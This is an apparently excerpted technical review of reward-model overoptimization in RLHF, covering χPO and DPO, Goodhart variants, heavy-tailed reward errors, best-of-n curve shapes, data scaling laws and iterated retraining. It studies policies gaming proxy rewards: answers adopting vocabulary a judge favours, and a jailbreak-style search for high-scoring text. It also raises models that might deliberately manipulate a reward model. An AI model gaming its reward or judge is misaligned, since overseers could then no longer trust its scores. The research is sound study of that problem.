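An example from the paper shows why this helps. A reference policy gives a decent answer (worth 0.5) 50% of the time, an excellent one (worth 1) 5% of the time, a rare useless one (worth 0) 5% of the time, and a common useless one the remaining 40% of the time. Ten comparisons have about a 12% chance of including neither rare answer. The data then can't distinguish the two, so suppose the reward model swaps their rewards. With k = 0.1, the best policy under the KL penalty gives the useless rare answer 94% of the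 time and averages a true reward of 0.03, compared with 0.30 for the reference policy. Under the combined penalty, the best policy gives that answer 26% of the time and averages 0.36, because it still mostly gives the decent answer.

Huang and colleagues then tested χPO on Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. The table gives win rates against a baseline in percent, with GPT-4o as the judge:

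| k | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

χPO did far better when the penalty was weak or training went on too long. At their best settings in the table, however, the two methods were within the margin of error of each other. χPO also stayed much closer to the reference policy at the same k, so the rows don't compare equal amounts of optimization. The main benefit was that a badly chosen setting did less damage. Even so, χPO lost more than 8 points after four passes with k = 0.05.

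Nguyen and colleagues found a similar result. With k = 0.01, χPO was the only earlier method in their comparison that avoided the decline. With a standard penalty and one pass through Anthropic's data, χPO won 67.2% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, while DPO won 71.1%.

Their own method reached 74.0%. It weights each training pair according to how likely the current policy is to write the two responses, relative to the reference policy, and caps very large weights. As the policy moves away from the responses in the data, the weights shrink and so do the updates. With a weak penalty, training on Reddit summaries effectively stopped by itself at about d = 5.5, or 30 nats. The method thus works like early stopping but doesn't need a judge to choose the stopping point.

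In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) prove that the DPO loss can also be derived from an optimization problem that penalizes departures from the reference policy only on responses in the data. The derivation of DPO therefore doesn't guarantee that the policy stays close to the reference policy on other responses. If some response outside the data has a reward at least as high as any in the data, the best policy for this second problem gives every response in the data at most 37% of its original probability. Their penalty, based on the squared logarithm of the probability ratio, removes this forced reduction. They report that training with it was more robust to overoptimization than DPO on Reddit summaries and did about as well on standard benchmarks.

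The guarantee for χPO assumes that the reference policy generated the responses in the data, but developers often train on responses from other models. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) avoid this assumption in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. They train an ensemble of DPO-style policies on separate parts of the data and favour responses to which every policy gives a reasonable probability. The method improved on DPO for models with 7 billion to 34 billion parameters, but the proof covers only a simplified setting with finite lists of prompts and responses. The policies also share their pretraining, and shared pretraining made ensembles of reward models less effective.

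## Why true reward rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues chose their formulas because they fit the data, so the formulas describe the rise and fall of true reward without explaining either. The rise is easier to explain. There are several competing explanations for the fall, which differ mainly in their assumptions about the reward model's errors.

### A ceiling on the rise

Bai and colleagues had found that reward rose roughly in proportion to d. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, shows that this is about the fastest rise possible. If the scores of the reference policy's responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, no policy at a given KL divergence can improve the average score by more than

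gain ≤ σ × √(2 × KL) = 1.41 × σ × d

The proof compares the optimized policy π with a second policy, q, which has the same form as the best policy under a KL penalty:

q = π_ref × exp(t × r) / Z

Here t can be any positive number, and r is the response's score measured from the reference average. Writing out the KL divergence of π from q gives

KL(π from q) = KL(π from π_ref) − t × gain + ln Z

A KL divergence is never negative, so t × gain can be at most KL + ln Z, where KL now stands for the divergence from the reference policy. For a bell curve, ln Z equals t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

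gain ≤ KL/t + tσ²/2

This holds for every t, so the tightest limit comes from the t that minimizes the right-hand side, √(2 × KL)/σ. The two terms are then equal and add up to σ × √(2 × KL). The result also holds for scores whose extremes are rarer than a bell curve's. Using a negative t gives the same limit on how far a policy can lower the average.

For a bell curve, q itself reaches the ceiling exactly, so ideal reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would follow the ceiling all the way up. Best-of-n sampling comes close, as this table shows in standard deviations:

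| n | KL divergence in nats | Ceiling | Average gain from best-of-n |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.13 | 1.03 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 2.52 | 2.34 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 3.44 | 3.24 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 4.47 | 4.27 |

The gain per unit of d increases slightly down the table, from 1.29 to 1.35. In the best-of-n proxy scores from 2022, it decreased slightly instead, which would happen if very high scores were a little rarer than under a bell curve.

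Mroueh points out that a better algorithm can't exceed the ceiling. At a given divergence, only a reference policy with more very high-scoring responses would raise it. Returns diminish quickly because doubling the ceiling takes four times the divergence. For best-of-n sampling, that means going from 64 responses per prompt to almost 900,000.

Gao and colleagues scaled their gold scores to a standard deviation of 1, so if extreme scores are no more common than in a bell curve, the gold reward also can't exceed 1.41 × d. How close it gets to that limit depends on how well the proxy tracks the gold reward.

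### Noise slows the rise but doesn't reverse it

Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves. Call their variances σ² and τ², and measure everything from its average. Gao and colleagues prove that, among responses with a proxy score of c,

average true reward = c × σ² / (σ² + τ²)

The fraction is the share of the proxy's variance that comes from true reward. Subtracting this share of the proxy score from the true reward leaves a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy score, because both the true reward and the part subtracted have covariance σ² with the proxy. For bell curves like these, no correlation means independence, so the remainder averages zero at every proxy score. The average true reward at a proxy score of c is therefore the share times c.

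If the noise varies as much as the true reward, true reward accounts for half the variance in proxy scores. The proxy scores then have a standard deviation of 1.41σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, and the best of 1,000 responses scores about 4.58σ above average. Its true reward is on average only 2.29σ above average, so half the apparent improvement is noise. Selecting with a noiseless proxy would have gained 3.24σ, so the noise reduces the possible gain by 29%.

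An ideal policy optimized against this noisy proxy gains exactly σ × d in true reward. When σ = 1, both 2022 formulas give the same result with α = 1 and β = 0. Tripling the noise variance lowers the slope to 0.71, but true reward still rises linearly with d.

The predicted gold reward also never falls, because the share stays positive however noisy the proxy is. Gao and colleagues saw the actual gold reward fall, and concluded that either the noise breaks these assumptions or another kind of Goodhart effect is present.

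### Reading alpha and beta as types of Goodhart's law

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* uses this result to interpret the two coefficients. The proxy reward rises roughly linearly with d, and noise alone would make the gold reward rise linearly too, but with a smaller slope. The paper therefore treats the difference between the proxy's slope and α as the amount of regressional Goodhart. It attributes the bending term, β, mainly to extremal Goodhart, as the policy moves towards responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. On this reading, β falls with reward-model size because larger reward models are more reliable on unfamiliar responses.

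Gao et al. expect causal Goodhart to look much like regressional Goodhart in these experiments. They do not expect adversarial Goodhart to affect the curves, because they think the models are too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. They warn that the formulas may not hold for models that can.

The reading has a consequence for developers who retrain the reward model as they go. Suppose a policy covers a distance d in k equal rounds, with a fresh reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the PPO formula becomes

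R = d × (α − β × ln d + β × ln k)

Retraining for k rounds adds β × d × ln k to the gold reward. It reduces the loss from unfamiliar responses but not the noise in α. With the earlier invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, four rounds would raise the gold reward at d = 4.5 from 1.79 to about 4.3. Gao and colleagues note that this can't continue beyond some number of rounds. In this example, it must stop before thirteen rounds, which would take the gold reward past Mroueh's ceiling of 1.41 × d.

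In an online discussion of the paper, one reader doubted that Goodhart effects separate so neatly into the terms of a formula. A coauthor replied that at least one part of the regressional type, noise that meets the proof's assumptions, does separate cleanly, but agreed that the rest is somewhat blurry.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an example that supports the reader's doubt. True rewards follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad responses perfectly, but adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the score of any response whose true reward is within 1 point of the average. The noise averages zero at every level of true reward, so it seems purely regressional.

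The true reward still falls as the score cutoff rises. Keeping the responses that score above 1, about 37% of them, gives an average true reward of 0.74. Keeping those that score above 3.5, about 3%, lowers the average to 0.31, because most of them are mediocre responses with errors that raised their scores.

As the threshold rises, the average climbs back towards 1, because the better of the mediocre responses need slightly less luck to pass. Kwa and colleagues incorrectly state that it goes to 0, but their point still holds, since with independent bell-curve noise the average would have risen without limit. A curve fitted to the first part of this example would have a positive β, even though the reward model's only fault is noise.

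### Features that the proxy leaves out

A proxy can also leave out something people value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a world with several attributes and assume people want more of each. Limited resources force trade-offs between the attributes, and the proxy counts only some of them.

In one example, a system recommends content. People care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure.

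Suppose the system starts with 1 point each for revenue and engagement and 7 points each for diversity and well-being, and that no attribute can fall below zero:

| Stage | Each rewarded attribute | Each omitted attribute | Proxy | True utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system puts few resources into the rewarded attributes, revenue and engagement, so shifting resources to them raises them a lot and lowers diversity and well-being only a little. Past the midpoint, each further point of revenue or engagement lowers diversity or well-being by more than a point. The system keeps shifting resources because the proxy doesn't include those losses. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that true utility eventually falls whichever two of the four attributes the proxy includes.

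They also prove that for the damage to be arbitrarily large, an omitted attribute must have enough room to fall, and gains in the other attributes must not be able to offset its losses indefinitely. If the constraint limited the sum of the attributes instead of the sum of their squares, each point taken from well-being would add one point of revenue, and true utility would stay the same however hard the system optimized.

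The model produces the right shape from simple assumptions, and Gao and colleagues note how similar its curves are to theirs. It fits language models less well because a reward model takes the whole response as input and can learn something about every feature that affects people's choices, so it usually gives a feature the wrong weight and seldom leaves it out entirely. The model also doesn't include KL divergence, so it can't predict where on the horizontal axis the peak should fall.

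In this model, the outcome improves when people can revise the proxy as the system changes the world. The equivalent in RLHF is retraining the reward model between rounds of optimization.

### Policies that run into a boundary

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the true reward can fall even when the proxy leaves nothing out. They studied small environments with finite numbers of states and actions, and represented each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state. The points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. The average proxy reward and the average true reward each rise steadily in their own direction across this solid, and the angle between the two directions measures how much the rewards differ.

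Steepest ascent on the proxy moves the policy in the proxy's direction. If the angle between that direction and the true reward's is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises too. Eventually the policy hits a face of the solid and can't go further in that direction, so it slides along the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy. That direction may lower the true reward.

Suppose the two directions are 60 degrees apart and the policy hits a face whose outward normal points halfway between them. Before the policy reaches the face, each unit of movement raises the proxy by 1 and the true reward by 0.5. Along the face, each unit raises the proxy by 0.5 and lowers the true reward by 0.5.

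True reward also rises and then falls for a policy that chooses between three responses. One is useless, with a true reward of 0; one is good, with a true reward of 1; and one is overrated, with a true reward of 0.5 but the highest proxy score. If the policy gives each a third of the time, the true reward averages 0.5. Optimization first removes the useless response, and an even mix of the other two averages 0.75. The only way left to raise the proxy score is to replace the good response with the overrated one, which brings the average true reward back to 0.5.

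Karwowski and colleagues tested how often optimizing a proxy makes the true reward fall. They used grid worlds, decision trees and randomly generated environments, with random true rewards and proxies at varying angles to them. The true reward dropped in 19.3% of 30,400 cases, and a smaller angle made a drop less likely. The percentage depends on how the team generated the environments and rewards, so it isn't an estimate for language models, but it shows that optimizing an imperfect proxy often causes no decline.

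The geometry also gives a stopping rule. A developer who knows an upper limit on the angle can stop when the proxy's gain per unit of movement falls below the sine of that angle times the proxy's steepest possible gain. In the 60-degree example, the threshold is 0.87. The gain drops from 1 to 0.5 at the face, so the rule stops the policy there. The rule prevented every decline in the experiments, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any true reward within the angle could fall, even though the actual true reward would often have kept rising.

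Nobody can compute the solid or its faces for a language model, because there are far too many possible responses. The account is more useful for explaining why true reward can fall after a long rise when the easy improvements run out, even though the proxy's error stays the same.

### Errors with heavy tails

El-Mhamdi and Hoang showed that the outcome of selection depends on how common very large errors are, but they did not establish how common these errors are in reward models. Kwa and colleagues worked out how such errors would affect training with a KL penalty, and then looked for them.

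A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. When scores have a heavy tail, a policy can reach a very high average score while staying close to the original policy. Suppose the original policy's responses score above t with probability 1/t³, so that one in a billion scores above 1,000. A policy that gives such responses 1% of the time raises the average score by about 15, with a KL divergence from the original policy of only 0.15 nats. If scores followed a bell curve with the same standard deviation, the same divergence could raise the average by no more than about 0.5.

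More extreme responses can raise the average score with even less KL divergence. If 0.001% of the policy's responses score above a million, the average rises by the same 15 points, with a divergence of about 0.0003 nats. Nearly all the policy's responses are unchanged, so if the extreme scores are errors, the true reward hardly improves. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. A KL penalty doesn't prevent it, because the divergence is too small to incur much of a penalty.

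The result is the opposite when the errors and the true reward are independent and both have light tails. Weakening the KL penalty then raises the true reward without limit, provided the true reward has no upper limit.

To find out which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and another, Starling, with 7 billion. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The distributions of scores looked roughly like bell curves, except that the shape was ambiguous for Starling's scores on random tokens.

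Random samples rarely include extreme cases, so the team also used a search algorithm of the kind used to find jailbreaks to look for text that Starling would score very highly. The best text it found was extremely improbable and scored only moderately well. A policy that produced this text 1% of the time would move more than 13 nats from the Llama model and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. The search found no sign of heavy tails, though it covered only a tiny part of the possible texts.

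If OpenAI's 2022 reward models resembled the open ones, which did not have heavy tails, then heavy tails don't explain the decline in true reward. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the errors must depend on the true reward. Training a policy toward large errors may produce responses with features that the reward model scores highly but people dislike. The summaries that doubled in length when Eisenstein and colleagues trained against an ensemble may be an example. Kwa and colleagues also mention that OpenAI's reward models, unlike the open ones, may have had heavy tails.

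If true reward ends up lower than it started, the reward model's errors must depend on true reward. Among responses to which the reward model adds the same error, those with higher true reward also have higher proxy scores, so selection on the proxy favours them. This holds for every size of error, so if errors are independent of true reward, selection can't bring the average true reward below that of the reference policy. Heavy-tailed errors can cancel all the gain in true reward even if they are independent of it.

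This argument applies to methods that choose among responses by proxy score alone. PPO can also change responses in ways unrelated to the score, and DPO's loss does not determine the probabilities of responses outside its training data, so both can lose true reward in other ways too.

### One peak, under a condition

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, examine what shapes the true-reward curve can take under best-of-n sampling.

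Their analysis again ranks responses by proxy score, from u = 0 to u = 1, and treats true reward as a function of rank. For example, if true reward is u − u¹⁰, it rises until about the 77th percentile and then falls to zero at the highest proxy score. The average of uᵏ for the best of n draws by proxy score is n/(n + k), so the average true reward is n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 10), which peaks at n = 3.

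Khalaf and colleagues prove that such a curve has at most one turning point. They state this for any bounded true reward, but it needs a further condition, which is that the true reward itself turns at most once along the proxy's ranking. Adding 0.6 × u¹⁰⁰ to the example breaks that condition by making the responses at the very top good again, and the curve then turns twice:

| n | Average true reward for u − u¹⁰ | With 0.6 × u¹⁰⁰ added |
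| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| 50 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.55 |

A developer who saw the right-hand column only up to n = 50 would conclude that sampling beyond n = 3 is harmful, although n = 1,000 gives the best result in the table.

When the condition does hold, four shapes are possible. The slope of the true reward at each end of the proxy's ranking determines which one occurs:

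| Shape | True reward at the bottom of the ranking | True reward at the top of the ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steady improvement | Rises with rank | Rises with rank |
| Reward hacking: a rise, then a fall | Rises with rank | Falls with rank |
| "Reward grokking": a fall, then a rise | Falls with rank | Rises with rank |
| Immediate decline | Falls with rank | Falls with rank |

The top of the ranking is more informative than the bottom, because results at large n depend almost entirely on the top. The bottom can mislead because sampling starts at n = 1, so if the true reward starts to fall near the bottom of the ranking, its peak lies below n = 1 and every extra sample lowers it.

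The result also applies to the optimal policy under a KL penalty, which reweights responses by their proxy scores. It may not apply to a policy trained with PPO, because that policy may differ from the optimal one.

In one test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the proxy match the true reward except among the highest-scoring responses, where they reversed the relationship. Even when they reversed only the top 5%, a softer selection rule, which sometimes picks a response other than the highest-scoring one, did about 10% better than ordinary best-of-n sampling from about n = 50 onward, because the best of 50 responses has a 92% chance of coming from the top 5%. A reward model can therefore be accurate for nearly all responses and still fail under moderate selection.

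The best n is easy to find when the curve has a single peak, and the team provides an algorithm for finding it. The algorithm needs true scores for a sample of responses, which a developer could get from a stronger but more expensive judge.

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, stresses that proxy error alone doesn't determine the curve's shape, since errors that leave the ranking unchanged do no harm. The true reward may also stay flat. In one production system, a prompt change raised the share of explanations that passed an automated judge from 23.1% to 80.0%, because the answers adopted vocabulary that scored well with the judge. The system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

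Wahi adds that distance from the reference policy doesn't determine how bad the failure is. A small move can be enough to exploit a flaw already present in the reference policy's responses, and a larger move may lead to responses that the proxy scores accurately.

### The fitted formulas against the theory

The gold reward in the 2022 experiment can't literally fall without limit as d grows, although both formulas predict that it will. Gao and colleagues describe β as producing "an unbounded loss of utility" in the limit. But a reward model gives every response a finite score, and with a maximum length there are only finitely many responses, so the average gold reward can't go below the lowest score.

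Under best-of-n sampling, the gold reward curve must eventually level off. As n grows, the method almost always selects the response that the proxy ranks highest for each prompt, so the gold reward approaches that response's gold score. The true KL divergence also stops growing, so the far end of a fitted curve may describe distances that no best-of-n policy can reach. In an example from *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, the highest-scoring of 200 possible outputs has a probability of one in 100,000. The divergence rises in steps as sampling finds better outputs, and it cannot exceed 11.5 nats.

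Mroueh's ceiling provides another test of the formulas. It limits gains and losses to 1.41 × d when gold scores have a standard deviation of 1 and light tails. With the earlier invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n formula stays within these limits until about 146 nats, beyond which it predicts a larger loss than any policy could cause. The PPO formula with α = 1 and β = 0.4 exceeds the limit on losses only beyond about 175,000 nats. It also exceeds the limit on gains below about 0.13 nats, because of its known defect near the origin. Both formulas exceed the limit on losses only at distances far beyond those in the experiments.

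None of these theories derives either formula. Mroueh comes closest, with an upper limit on the gold reward under reinforcement learning. It assumes that the proxy overestimates the gold reward by an amount that grows at least in proportion to a KL divergence, at a rate δ:

gold gain ≤ 1.41 × σ × d − δ × KL*

This would have the form of the best-of-n formula if KL* were d², but KL* is the divergence of a different policy, one optimized for the gold reward itself. The limit applies to reinforcement learning, where a different formula fitted. The decline also follows directly from the assumption about overestimation.

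For best-of-n sampling, Mroueh assumes that the proxy and the gold reward never differ by more than some amount ε. The average gold reward can then fall by at most 2ε from its peak, because the average proxy reward never falls as n grows and the average gold reward stays within ε of it. A developer could rule out a serious decline by showing that ε is small, but ε is the largest error on any possible response, so tests on ordinary responses can't measure it.

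## How much preference data allows how much optimization

A reward model's errors depend partly on how many comparisons it was trained on, though explanations of the decline mostly take those errors as given. In 2022 Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons led to a higher peak, but they could not state a law for α and β, which changed too irregularly with the amount of data.

Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026. Let M be the number of comparisons and K the KL budget, which is the largest divergence from the reference policy that the developer allows. Under their law, the largest attainable gain in true reward grows roughly in proportion to

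√(min(ln M, K))

When the budget K for how far the policy can move is small, it limits the reward, as in Mroueh's ceiling. Once K is large, the limit comes from the amount of preference data, and letting the policy move further does not increase the reward.

### Why the data set a ceiling

The law comes from a simplified model in which a policy picks responses from a large pool. Each response has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and is admissible for a given prompt with probability p. Labellers choose M pairs of responses without knowing the rewards or the prompt, then compare the responses in each pair. Given the labels and the prompt, the policy picks an admissible response. Its gain is the average true reward of its picks minus the average true reward of the pool.

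Aouad and colleagues prove that for every policy

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

The limit from K follows from the same argument as Mroueh's ceiling. The limit from M takes five steps:

1. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. Because the rewards are independent, the labels reveal nothing about any other response, so picking one of the others gains zero on average.
2. No policy can therefore do better than one that knows the exact reward of every compared response. It would pick the best admissible one, or settle for a gain of zero if they were all below average. Call its gain Z.
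3. For any positive t, exp(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of exp(t × reward) over the admissible compared responses, because Z is either zero or one of those rewards. There are at most 2pM such responses on average, and for a bell curve exp(t × reward) averages exp(t²σ²/2). The average of exp(tZ) is therefore at most (1 + 2pM) × exp(t²σ²/2).
4. An exponential curve bends upwards, so exp(t × average Z) can't exceed the average of exp(tZ). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives: average Z ≤ ln(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2.
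5. Choosing the t that makes the right-hand side smallest, as in Mroueh's proof, gives σ × √(2 × ln(1 + 2pM)).

The logarithm appears because the highest of many draws from a bell curve rises very slowly with the number of draws, and more comparisons only increase the number of draws available to the policy.

A policy can come close to this ceiling if the labellers rank a group of about √(2M) responses by comparing every pair. For example, 300,000 comparisons are enough to rank 774 responses. The policy then picks the highest-ranked admissible response, as far as K allows. For a fixed p and large M and K, its gain falls short of the ceiling by a factor of at most about √2. The result has the same form when labels are noisy, because each response's share of wins averages over hundreds of comparisons.

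The theory also suggests that the budget K should grow in step with ln(pM), so doubling the data allows about 0.69 nats more. Doubling n in best-of-n sampling uses the same amount, so twice as many comparisons support about twice as many samples per prompt.

Going from 150,000 to 300,000 comparisons adds little reward, because it raises √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons, from 3.45 to 3.55, or about 3%. Doubling √(ln M) from its value at 600 comparisons would take 130 billion comparisons.

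### A test with a larger gold model

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues repeated the 2022 design with newer models. The gold model was a reward model with 70 billion parameters, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The team took 1,000 prompts from Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. A reference policy generated 600 responses to each prompt, and the gold model compared them in 300 pairs. The team varied the number of prompts to produce training sets of 600 to 300,000 comparisons.

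The team then ran best-of-n sampling on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward each proxy reached at any n. They also tried exponential tilting, which reweights the 8,192 sampled responses by their proxy scores to approximate the best policy under a KL penalty.

For each combination of proxy size, label type and method, they fitted the formula a + b × √(ln M) to the peaks of ten reward models trained on different amounts of data. They compared it with formulas that used ln M, √M or M instead. The table gives R², the share of the variation in peak reward that each formula accounts for, in four of the ten combinations:

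| Proxy parameters | Labels | Method | √(ln M) | ln M | √M |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion | Clean | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 |
| 4 billion | Clean | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 |

The √(ln M) fits had R² between 0.95 and 0.99 in all ten cases. The fits were looser for the noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the clean ones. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse in every case, so the experiment is good evidence that returns to data diminish steeply.

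### What the fit does not settle

The evidence for the square root itself is weaker. For the smallest proxy, plain ln M fits about as well, and slightly better when the labels are noisy. Statistical tests favour the square root for the two larger proxies with clean labels, but it fits only slightly better.

The two formulas are hard to tell apart because they have nearly the same shape between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They would differ more at 300 million comparisons, where the extra data would add 85% of the improvement seen so far under √(ln M) and 111% under ln M.

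A 3% rise in √(ln M) does not necessarily mean a 3% rise in reward, because the constant a in the fitted line need not be zero. On any such line, doubling the data from 150,000 to 300,000 comparisons produces about a tenth of the total improvement between 600 and 300,000.

The number of prompts and the number of reward-model updates changed along with M in the experiment. The smallest training set had two prompts and was used for a single update, while the largest had 1,000 prompts and was used for 500. The results therefore can't show whether 300,000 comparisons on a few prompts would have worked as well. In 2022, extra updates on repeated data had made no difference, which suggests that the variety of the data matters more than the number of updates.

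A bigger gap between the theory and the experiment concerns generalization. The theory assumes that a label on one response reveals nothing about responses outside the comparisons, but every test response in the experiment was new to the proxy, so all the improvement came from what the proxy had learned about responses in general. The experiment also used each response in only one pair. In the theoretical model, such data would limit the gain to 0.56σ however large M was, because the policy could only pick a response known to have beaten one other. Aouad and colleagues describe p as a rough stand-in for how well preference data generalize across prompts. The theory may still describe the right kind of limit if its "responses" stand for types of response, but the formula's main support is its fit to the data.

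The law also describes the best attainable reward, and doesn't predict how much true reward is lost to over-optimization. Once K exceeds the data limit, the formula gives a plateau. The proof that a policy can get close to the ceiling uses an ideal proxy, which scores each response by its average true reward given the labels. Optimizing this proxy harder can't reduce the average true reward, but trained reward models don't have that guarantee.

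A developer would still need to know when to stop optimizing. The researchers found the best n for each proxy by looking at the gold reward, which is normally unavailable, and they fitted the height of the peak, not its location. The advice to let K grow with ln(pM) is therefore largely untested. The experiment also used no human labels and trained no policy, and the team leaves both for future work.

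Data can look more valuable when researchers measure the preference model alone. *WorldPM* (2025) reports training models of 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on 15 million preferences from public forums, and finds scaling laws similar to the power laws for language models. The models improved steadily at detecting deceptive features as data and model size grew, but showed no such trend on subjective preferences. These results are compatible with a logarithmic law for reward, because steady improvement in predicting choices could still bring diminishing gains after optimization.

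### Which policy wrote the responses

M counts every comparison equally, but some are more useful than others. Bai and colleagues trained two 52-billion-parameter policies, using preference datasets of the same size. One dataset contained only comparisons from their early models. The other contained equal parts of these early comparisons, comparisons of best-of-n responses, and comparisons collected from newer policies during the project. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixture.

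An optimized policy produces responses that are rare in older data, and its reward model is most likely to score these responses incorrectly. Developers therefore often work in rounds, collecting comparisons of the current policy's responses, retraining the reward model, and optimizing again.

### The predicted gain from several rounds

The PPO formula of Gao and colleagues predicts that covering a distance d in k equal rounds, instead of one, adds β × d × ln k to the gold reward. (This k counts rounds and has nothing to do with the budget K.) The extra reward arises because each round covers only d/k and gains

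(d/k) × (α − β × ln(d/k))

where ln(d/k) equals ln d − ln k. Two rounds add 0.69 × β × d, and four rounds add twice that. The formula also implies that every round contributes the same amount.

The prediction depends on two assumptions: that α and β stay the same from round to round, and that the distances add up, as they would if the policy kept moving in the same direction. Four rounds of 5 nats each would then take the policy to 80 nats, because d would be four times as large and the divergence is d squared. If each round went in an unrelated direction, the squares would add instead, and the total would be 20 nats. Gao and colleagues based the second assumption on single training runs, in which the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. They listed both assumptions as open to testing.

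### Four rounds in practice

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with the same 7-billion-parameter gold model as Coste and colleagues. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the proxy reward models had 70 million or 160 million. In each round, the gold model compared pairs of the latest policy's responses to 1,000 instructions. The team then trained a new proxy and ran 6,000 steps of PPO.

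The experiments varied how much each round carried over from earlier ones. The best method trained the reward model on the pooled comparisons from all rounds, but restarted the policy from the reference policy each round. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the policy was more than about 200 nats from the reference policy. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at large distances, although some overoptimization remained.

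The gains shrank from round to round and began to level off after three rounds, whereas the 2022 prediction implies equal gains. Pooling alone could produce this pattern, because it raised M from 1,000 to 4,000, and √(ln M) increases by 0.13 in the second round, 0.07 in the third and 0.05 in the fourth. The first increases in M may also have helped unusually much, since the 2022 reward models learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

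Fresh comparisons help even when the number of comparisons stays the same, so the amount of data can't be the whole explanation. Reward models trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons led to much better policies in the fourth round than in the first, though not as good as the policies from reward models trained on the pooled data.

The best recipe violates both 2022 assumptions. The policy returns to its starting point in every round, so its distances don't accumulate across rounds. The coefficients α and β also changed, because the improvement came from better reward models. With constant coefficients, each round would have repeated the first.

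Continuing from the previous round's policy matched the assumptions most closely but performed worst. The policy overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered, and its average gold reward was no higher than zero in the third and fourth. By then its responses had also become less varied, which left fewer different responses to learn from in further training. Starting each round partway between the previous round's starting point and its final policy led to steady improvement, but the worst runs did not recover.

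The formula recommends many short rounds, but Wolf and colleagues trained long enough to overoptimize in the first round, so this was not quite a fair test. Stopping earlier might have left a policy worth training further. Their results mainly show that fresh labels do not reliably repair a policy that is already overoptimized.

### When new labels don't correct old errors

New comparisons can also be uninformative. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes policies that learned to amplify a bias in their preference data until nearly every response showed it. In each further round, the researchers sampled responses to 2,560 new prompts from the best policy so far and had GPT-4.1 rank them. They added these rankings to the old data, trained a new reward model and restarted policy training from the initial policy.

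The bias became weaker over the rounds, but the policies' win rates also improved less. Because almost all the new responses were biased, most of the new comparisons were between two biased responses and could not train the reward model to penalize the bias. They helped mainly by diluting the older pairs in which only the preferred response was biased. More varied responses would probably have given the judge more to correct.

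In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue that retraining can even reinforce a reward model's errors, because the policy generates the examples the reward model learns from. They demonstrated this in an artificial task where the outputs are points in a ten-dimensional space and the true reward peaks at one point. The reward model was a small neural network trained on the 50 most recent outputs. The policy first approached the peak, then drifted away despite constant retraining. This was more likely when the network was too small to represent the true reward, so more labels could not have made it accurate everywhere.

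Their remedy adjusts a response's score according to how retraining would change it. A response whose score is likely to fall is probably overrated, so the policy avoids it. They tested this on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, estimating the change from two successive versions of the reward model. The resulting policy won 54.6% of comparisons against one from ordinary retraining, excluding ties. The advantage is modest, and the test doesn't show how badly ordinary retraining had gone wrong. It does suggest why β might rise between rounds, especially with a small reward model.

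### Fifteen versions of a chatbot

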